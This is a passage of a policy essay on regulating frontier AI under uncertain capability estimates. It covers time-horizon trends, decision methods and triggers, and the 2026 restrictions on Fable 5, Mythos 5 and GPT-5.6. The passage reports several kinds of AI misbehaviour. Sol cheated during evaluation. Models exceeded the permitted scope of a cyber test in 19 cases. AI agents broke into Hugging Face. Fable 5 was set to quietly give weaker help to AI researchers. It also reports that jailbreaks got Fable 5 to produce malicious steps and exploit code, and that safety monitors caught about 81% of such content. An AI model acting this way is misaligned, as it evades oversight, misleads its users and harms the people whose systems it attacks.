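A factor of ten is about 12 months of progress. The gap between METR's estimates of 11 and 71 hours is about nine and a half months, and the gap between 11 and 270 hours is about 16 and a half. At the older doubling time of seven months, the larger gap would be 32 months.

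Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. Even if Sol's horizon was 11 hours, leading models would reach 40 less than seven months later. The parties were therefore disagreeing about whether the rule would require the safeguards in June 2026 or around the new year. In either case, the developer would have to start building them soon.

The growth in time horizons also limits what a slow study can contribute. If the trend held, the leading models would have ten times Sol's horizon by the time a year-long trial of Sol was finished. The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory has this problem, since it tested models from mid-2025. METR's November 2026 results, which made the 270-hour estimate hard to believe, came five months after the evaluation of Sol. Horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that time.

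Some findings remain useful after a model is replaced, such as how quickly hospitals install security fixes, how long skilled people take to do hard tasks, and how well test scores predict performance on real work. A regulator can reasonably fund slow research on questions like these and rely on fast tests for the model it is assessing.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The calculations so far assume that information arrives whatever the regulator does, as do Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, some industries may be unable to give it up afterwards, and society grows more confident with each year that passes without one. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. A faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption, because the damage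 it could do grows as well.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that harms show up only when people use the technology. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 10 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 10%. If society can adopt the technology fully and then withdraw it if it proves harmful, the expected value of adoption is 1 − 10μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, where μ is the chance of harm. The total is positive up to a chance of about 18%, so learning from use can justify adopting a technology that would otherwise not be worthwhile. If society can't withdraw the technology, full adoption at the start is best only when the chance is below about 5%. At 10%,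 the best policy is to adopt it halfway and look for harm.

Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which are serious but not unprecedented. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself would be the evidence that the technology is dangerous.

METR could learn how to treat Sol's cheating runs, and whether Sol could finish longer tasks, without a public release. But only people trying to misuse Sol could show whether its safeguards would hold against them. A limited preview gives some of that evidence, though the approved users may be the people least likely to attempt misuse.

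*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning in a model where the firm knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm it causes. The best policy in the model is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period and raises the cap as evidence comes in, though the firm may always go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result over everything the firm might know or want. The regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is dangerous to set the cap, so the theorem helps a regulator deal with a secretive developer, but it doesn't settle which estimate to use when experts disagree.

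### Robust decision making

Ziosi and colleagues say it is an open problem which decision methods suit the release of frontier models when uncertainty is high. One candidate is robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts it with the usual approach of predicting first and then acting, which under deep uncertainty leads either to gridlock over the forecast or to a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

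An analyst using robust decision making starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. The parties first agree on their goals, the available actions and the facts they dispute. The analyst then runs the policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different values for the disputed facts each time, and looks for what the failures have in common. The parties change the policy to deal with those failures and run it again. They use probabilities only at the end, if at all, to judge whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

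The payoff table is simple enough to show this on a small scale. Take only the low and high states, and suppose the chance of high capability could be 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%. Suppose also that the losses at high capability could be half those in the table, the same, twice as large or four times as large. That makes 24 possible futures, and the conditional licence does worse than access restriction in ten of them. One condition describes all ten:

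odds of high capability × size of losses > 1/5

where a size of 1 means the losses in the table. The parties no longer have to agree on either number separately. Someone who expects small losses and someone who thinks high capability very unlikely can both support the licence, and both can see what would change their minds. The failures are also lopsided: at worst the licence does about 30 units worse than restriction, while at best it does about 4 better. A natural improvement is a licence that turns into restricted access when evidence suggests that the condition holds.

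The method can only be as good as the model and the range of futures the analyst tries. Engineers can use tested models for water supply or flooding. Nobody has a comparable model for predicting harm from a capability score, so a larger version of this exercise would mostly explore the analyst's assumptions, though it could still show which of them matter.

### Adaptive pathways and triggers

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, adds estimates of when each action might need replacing. Planners first list their goals and the possible actions. For each action, they identify a tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer meets the goals, and estimate when that condition might arrive in different futures. They map the routes from one action to the next and choose a first action that leaves good routes open. They also choose signposts,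 the indicators they will monitor, and triggers, the values at which they will switch actions. A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the next action.

London's flood defences are a well-known example of this kind of planning. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates, has closed against storm surges since the 1980s. In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan of 2012, England's Environment Agency compared sequences of measures under different amounts of sea level rise. It concluded that it could maintain and improve the existing defences and wait until around 2050 to decide on a new barrier, which would be a very large commitment. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and this monitoring led it to bring later steps forward. In 2023, after a review, it announced that it needed to decide on a new barrier by 2040 and raise some defences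 upriver by 2050 instead of 2065.

Signposts and triggers for a frontier model could look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Credible estimates of the 50% time horizon | The highest passes 40 hours | Prepare stronger safeguards and order a second evaluation |
| The same estimates | The lowest passes 40 hours | Require the stronger safeguards |
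| Cheating during evaluation | It changes the estimate by more than a factor of three | Have another evaluator repeat the test with new tasks |
| Attempts to get round safeguards | Testers find a method that works repeatedly | Narrow access until the developer fixes it |
| Serious incidents | Investigators trace one to the model | Suspend the use involved |
| Rival models | An equally capable model is free to download | Review whether restrictions still prevent any harm |

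In June 2026, Sol would have set off the first and third triggers but not the second. The regulator could have started to prepare without first deciding which of METR's figures to believe.

Lead times are much more demanding here than on the Thames. If a new safeguard takes six months to build and horizons double every 3.6 months, the developer has to start when the horizon is about a third of the threshold for needing the safeguard, or about 13 hours for a 40-hour threshold. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends automatic triggers together with quarterly or half-yearly reviews. Horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 between quarterly reviews and 3.2 between half-yearly ones, so a regulator that relied on half-yearly reviews could fail to notice that a threshold had been crossed until horizons were far above it.

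Mengesha warns that when triggers are badly set, false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. Companies resist precise triggers because vague ones leave them room to bargain. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies, so that each could plan around the others.

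People sometimes commit to a trigger and keep to it. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, the policy analyst Dean Ball recalls opposing SB 1047 because AI models could not yet reflect on their work and correct their own mistakes. He said publicly that he would reconsider if they learned to. A few weeks after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, he decided that it met his condition and changed his view of the risk. A law took much longer to follow, and he supported SB 53, the bill's successor, a year later.

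### How much evidence to demand

A regulator that waits also has to decide how much evidence would be enough. Xavier discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that AI regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policy.

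Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements and reply that requiring too much evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from being produced. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products because the documents could be used against them in court, so there may be little evidence to find unless the law requires companies to keep records. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A run of successes can mislead too, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before its crew died on the tenth flight. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed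 regulation for years by calling for more research.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them register models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. The paper recommends 15 measures and reported in February 2025 that the United States had fully adopted one of them, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

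The formula for the two errors supports this distinction, because a rule is justified at a lower probability of danger when a false alarm is less harmful. Registering a harmless model is a small burden, so a registration rule needs much less evidence than a ban, even though it prevents less harm directly. Someone who demands 90% confidence of danger before any regulation is implicitly treating a false alarm as nine times worse than a missed danger. That might be reasonable for a ban on a useful product if the feared harm is small, but it makes little sense for a registration rule.

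The two camps agree on more than their argument suggests. Bommasani and his colleagues also want model registration, testing and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no particular role. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) are wary of rules aimed at particular models, but in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* they still consider reducing uncertainty arguably the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now. The camps still disagree about what developers may do before the evidence arrives, and process rules don't settle that. More disclosure doesn't always produce a clear answer either. OpenAI told METR about Sol's misbehaviour and shared its own benchmark scores, but METR still could not give a robust estimate.

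Winter and Bullock think governments should regulate little for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well. They want developers to report safety information to the government, a burden they compare to about five companies each sending an email every few months. They also recommend independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. They would have an agency, rather than a statute, define which models the rules cover so that the definition could change quickly. They argue that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will start too late.

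Two months after their essay appeared, the US government was relying on export rules and informal requests to control frontier models, which gives their warning some support. But their plan assumes that the new capacity will be in place before serious harm occurs, and expertise is of limited use to an agency that has no legal power to act on it. They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit, since even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. Phillips-Robins wanted agencies to back up this kind of reasoning, from small probabilities and enormous stakes, with a plausible argument in words.

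For Sol, METR lacked long tasks with reliable human completion times. Having four people attempt each of fifty 100-hour tasks would take 20,000 hours of skilled work, or about $3 million at $150 an hour. Writing the tasks would cost more, but with enough people working in parallel, the attempts could be finished in under a month.

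## Restricting who may use a model

A regulator can limit a model to certain users while evaluators gather better evidence. The US government did this twice in June 2026, first with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, including Sol.

### How access restrictions work

The simplest restriction is a list of approved customers. Anthropic's first Mythos model was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software and turning them into attacks, and in April 2026 the company released it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the programme began with 12 US technology and financial companies, which were to fix their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic soon added about 40 US software companies. The government then approved a list of 111 organisations,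 many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Such lists tend to grow because every organisation with software to protect has a reason to join.

A developer can also check who its users are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a programme in which security professionals who verify their identity get help that OpenAI refuses to other users. A similar programme vets biology laboratories. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks their most dangerous requests.

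Governments usually limit use by country through export controls, which require a licence to send a technology abroad. US rules also count giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that serves millions of people online rarely knows their nationality, so a limit on foreigners can lead it to block everyone.

Finally, a developer can release a version with fewer abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic intends the classifiers to allow debugging and secure coding but block requests for malware and for penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), which security professionals do every day. They also block many requests that are probably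 harmless, to leave a margin for error. Anthropic plans to keep blocking penetration testing in Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to trustworthy users, so better identity checks would let it remove fewer abilities.

The safety of a reduced version depends on its safeguards. A "jailbreak" is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a sufficiently general one would turn Fable 5 into something close to Mythos 5.

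### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the same day, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute said his team had gotten malicious answers to single questions from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, the team sometimes got it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

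Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply, and shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter forbidding it to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. Anthropic could not check nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off every customer.

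In the letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak. But Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

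That leaves Amazon's findings as the main evidence. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the findings at Anthropic's request, said that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask. Anthropic ran its tests in its own defence, but if the results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models on the market.

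No official publicly cited a capability estimate. One official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government. This is in effect a capability threshold, but it is defined by a model instead of a test score, so a developer can't easily tell whether its own model has reached it. The dispute was about safeguards. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so a better measurement of its capability would not have settled whether Fable 5 was safe to sell.

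Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate for certain trusted partners. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list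 at any time.

On 30 June the department removed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations.

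CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, the technical case for withdrawing Fable 5 from all users for 19 days looks weak.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before releasing the models to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan write that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them. Techopedia relays a report that Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval. If so, OpenAI's compliance was voluntary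 only in a narrow sense.

Officials published no evidence specific to Sol. According to Quartz, Sol's capabilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity were among the things that drew their attention. The most detailed public evidence came from OpenAI. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI summarised METR's evaluation in the system card, but under AI self-improvement, which was not the government's main concern. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the 24-fold range in METR's estimates did not affect who could use Sol.

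CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names the participants but does not report what CAISI measured or found. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but at least one published measure of the safeguards hardly changed. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitors caught 81.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content at the time of the preview and 80.6% according to the system card for the general release. The changes may have been to something else, and OpenAI had already done much of its own testing before the preview. In one early campaign, the best general-purpose jailbreak succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and OpenAI had since cut this to zero.

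The restriction ended after 13 days. On 7 July a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, because the executive order of 2 June required no permission.

OpenAI had objected from the start to making this kind of access process the default. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as teiss reports. The company argued that broad access would help cyber defenders. OpenAI already restricts some access itself, reserving its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology features for users it has vetted. It objects to the government choosing the users, and to closing a whole model when only some of its uses are dangerous. The second objection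 is stronger, because most people who wanted Sol in June had no interest in hacking.

### Precaution or quarrel

Defenders of the action against Anthropic describe it as a security precaution. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials called the export controls a last resort. The British results support their concern because they came from a government laboratory with no commercial stake in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had expanded the Glasswing list to include a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

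Others suspect that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal entirely arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold to base it on, and argues that the earlier dispute makes the motive hard to judge. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the withdrawal.

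Officials most likely had a real security concern and pursued it more harshly against Anthropic, a company they distrusted. The restriction on Sol suggests that they weren't only punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to limit its release two weeks later. But OpenAI had a month of talks followed by a request, while Anthropic had 90 minutes followed by a threat of criminal penalties. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. That remark could reflect a reasonable worry about a developer that dismisses a warning, or resentment of its defiance.

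Motive would matter less if the government had published criteria. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration did not seem to know what a company would have to do to satisfy it. Without criteria, nobody outside the government can judge whether it caught a real danger or raised a false alarm.

Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks. An assessor first scores how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. A jailbreak that adds nothing goes in the lowest level, where Anthropic would presumably put Amazon's jailbreak. This criterion is sensible, but it makes the scale more permissive over time because each release raises the baseline for the next.

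### Restricted distribution of a drug

Drug regulators have a more settled way of restricting access. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks only if people take special precautions, it can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. The strictest strategies limit who may prescribe, dispense or take the drug.

The severe acne drug isotretinoin can cause serious birth defects. Since 2006, everyone who prescribes, dispenses or takes it in the United States has had to register with the iPLEDGE programme. The programme later became a formal risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. Patients who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests and normally use two forms of contraception. Pharmacists can supply only a month's treatment at a time.

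iPLEDGE's results were modest. *The Impact of the iPLEDGE Program on Isotretinoin Fetal Exposure in an Integrated Health Care System* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) found about 3.1 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the looser programme that iPLEDGE replaced and 2.7 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *US Food and Drug Administration Reporting of Pregnancy and Pregnancy-Related Adverse Events Associated With Isotretinoin* (Tkachenko, Singer and colleagues, 2019) found that reported pregnancies peaked at 768 in 2006 and later settled at between 218 and 310 a year. Closer monitoring in iPLEDGE's first year may have inflated the peak, so the later fall isn't clear evidence that the programme worked. Registration controls who gets the drug, but it can't ensure that people use contraception or that it works.

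The programme also had costs. In December 2021 a change of computer system locked many patients out and interrupted their treatment.

Still, researchers could find out how well iPLEDGE worked, because the FDA had specified the harm it wanted to prevent and people had counted how often it happened. Nobody can do the same for the restrictions on Fable 5 and Sol. The FDA must also by law avoid unduly burdening patients' access, whereas the White House maintained that Sol's release had never needed permission. The analogy is limited because getting round a model's safeguards could harm thousands of strangers, far more than the one pregnancy a patient endangers by getting round iPLEDGE.

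### Whether fewer users means less harm

Restricting access rests on the assumption that a model with fewer users does less harm. This is true of harms that each user causes separately, such as small frauds or bad advice. If one user in 1,000 commits a fraud, halving the number of users halves the number of frauds.

It is less true when a single event is enough to cause a catastrophe. Let q be the chance that any one user manages a catastrophic misuse, N the number of users, and s the chance that someone steals the model whatever the size of the customer list. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

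P = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^N

if the events are independent and a theft always leads to catastrophe. The table assumes that q is one in a million and s is 2%. Both are invented.

| Users | Expected small frauds | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 5 million | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2% |

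Cutting access from ten million users to five million prevents half of the frauds but barely reduces the risk of catastrophe. A regulator has to cut access drastically to reduce that risk much. Below about 1,000 users, further cuts do almost nothing, because the main danger is then theft of the model, which only better security can reduce. In the earlier table of invented payoffs, restricting access led to only a small loss when capability was high, but that figure assumes the developer can prevent theft.

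Users aren't all equally dangerous, so a list of approved users that keeps out nearly all would-be attackers will reduce risk more than its length suggests. But an approved organisation may have thousands of employees, and an attacker may need only one employee's login. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, relays a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions. The report is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it.

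Some harms need no malicious user, as when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. On 3 August the UK institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cybersecurity test in 19 cases, two of them involving Sol. Expert evaluators ran those tests on simulated networks, and any list of trusted users would include them.

A restriction also achieves less once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download from 16 June, had cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. If that gap of about four months is typical, restricting a leading model delays attackers by a few months at most. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, which was the purpose of Glasswing, although Sol's 20 partners had only 13 days. A restriction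 should therefore be judged partly by how many flaws people fix while it lasts.

### What restriction costs

A short list of permitted users leaves out most of the people who need to make those repairs. Axios reported that the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stunted the cybersecurity capabilities of American allies, and a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Several European politicians responded by calling for AI that no foreign government could switch off. The former White House adviser Dean Ball argued in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the withdrawal also undercut the administration's programme for exporting American AI.

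Losing access to Mythos 5 probably affected ordinary programming less than the protests suggest, since the developers in Hua's study did about as well with Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was no substitute for specialists who needed Mythos 5 to find obscure flaws.

Limits on what a model will do can also mislead researchers. Anthropic originally had Fable 5 give less effective help with developing frontier AI models without telling users. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company agreed to make this limit visible after an outcry. An evaluator who didn't know about such a limit could easily mistake it for a lack of ability and underestimate the model.

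The chosen companies gain an advantage because they can repair their systems and build products with the new model while their competitors wait. This advantage is small over 13 days, but the first Glasswing partners had access to a Mythos model from April, and by 9 July Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow set of American organisations. The companies best placed to advise on a restriction may have interests of their own. Amazon, which supplied the report that led to the withdrawal, was a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors.

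Restricting access also limits what anyone can learn about a model. CAISI can measure a model's capabilities without a public release, and developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards for this purpose, as ExecutiveGov reports. It is much harder to find out before release how a model behaves with many kinds of people. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, the chance that it affects anyone in a group of 20 is only 2%, and the group would need about 3,000 users for that chance to reach 95%. Sol's 20 partners were companies with many staff, which improves the odds of finding a fault, but colleagues tend to use a model for similar work. A fault that appeared only in the work of small hospitals could have gone unnoticed however long the preview lasted.

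## Delaying a release

Approved customers can still misuse a model when access is restricted. Delaying its release prevents this while the delay lasts, and the other benefits of a delay depend largely on what ends it.

A fixed review period ends on a set date, whatever anyone has found. The developer can plan around it, and evaluators and defenders know how long they have, but it may be too short to resolve the disagreement about the model's capabilities.

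Holding a model until it passes a test protects the public better than a fixed delay if the test is sound, but a safe model must be able to pass. Suppose a developer could release a model only if the top of METR's 95% interval was below 40 hours. Opus 4.6, with an upper limit of 66 hours, would have failed in February, mainly because METR had too few hard tasks to set a tighter limit. A hold that depends on such an uncertain estimate can become an unintended ban.

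OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in the summer of 2026, and according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it did not say when the run would resume. An open-ended pause suits work of unpredictable length, such as rebuilding the security of research computers. But outsiders can't hold a company to it. OpenAI, for example, wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead but did not specify how much.

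### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government chose a fixed limit of 30 days on its access to a developer's model. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above a certain threshold and qualify as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

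The order covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it if the model was poor at hacking.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes them as coming before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so an open-ended restriction could follow the fixed review. Sol's limited preview lasted 13 days, but the order would have allowed a longer one.

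The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the same section still creates the benchmark a compulsory system would need. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. The order does not compel developers to take part, but those deciding whether to volunteer know what happened to Fable 5.

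CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the standards. Sol's evaluation gives some support to this objection, because one choice about marking changed METR's estimate by a factor of 24. If the NSA made a similar choice in a classified test, nobody outside the government could find out.

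### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had just spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his adviser David Sacks. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. An industry source told Axios that the 90 days might prevent companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

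According to WIRED, AI companies and Sacks had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. But executives at several of the largest companies also told officials that they couldn't put off an order forever, and senior aides revived it with a 30-day limit. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that others in the negotiations wanted to make the review compulsory. These accounts suggest that the parties chose 30 days as a political compromise, not because testing takes that long.

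In a statement carried by MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), Sacks argued that the shorter period would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, the review fits into time the developer would have spent preparing the release anyway. It then burdens the developer very little, but its benefit is limited to what officials can do with an early look at the model.

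### What fits into 30 days

A METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but in practice the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and an unreleased model needs special access controls. Thirty days is therefore enough for about two evaluations, one after the other.

A second evaluation of Sol on the same tasks would have had the same shortage of long ones, and METR's results from longer tasks came almost five months after the preview. Evaluators can use new tasks in a 30-day review only if they have written them and timed people on them before it starts. It is also unclear whether an outside evaluator such as METR counts as a trusted partner under the order. If it does, METR might have to wait until the government's 30 days are over to run its tests.

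A month can be enough to answer other questions. OpenAI first suspected that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity level, and concluded that it did after only 25 days of further evaluations. The company had full access to its own model and was testing the ability that mattered to the decision.

The table compares the three periods that people proposed for the executive order. The growth figures assume that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the model reveals a set of software flaws on the first day and that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days.

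| Review period | Two-week evaluations in sequence | Growth in the leading time horizon | Flaws still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 | 9% | 72% |
| 30 days | 2 | 21% | 50% |
| 90 days | 6 | 77% | 13% |

Fixing flaws is probably the best use of a short delay, because it helps no matter which capability estimate is right. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, so that the government can identify threats and coordinate a response. The June order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. If a model turns out to be weaker than people feared, it will reveal few flaws, and the developer will have lost a month.

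### GPT-6.1 Astra

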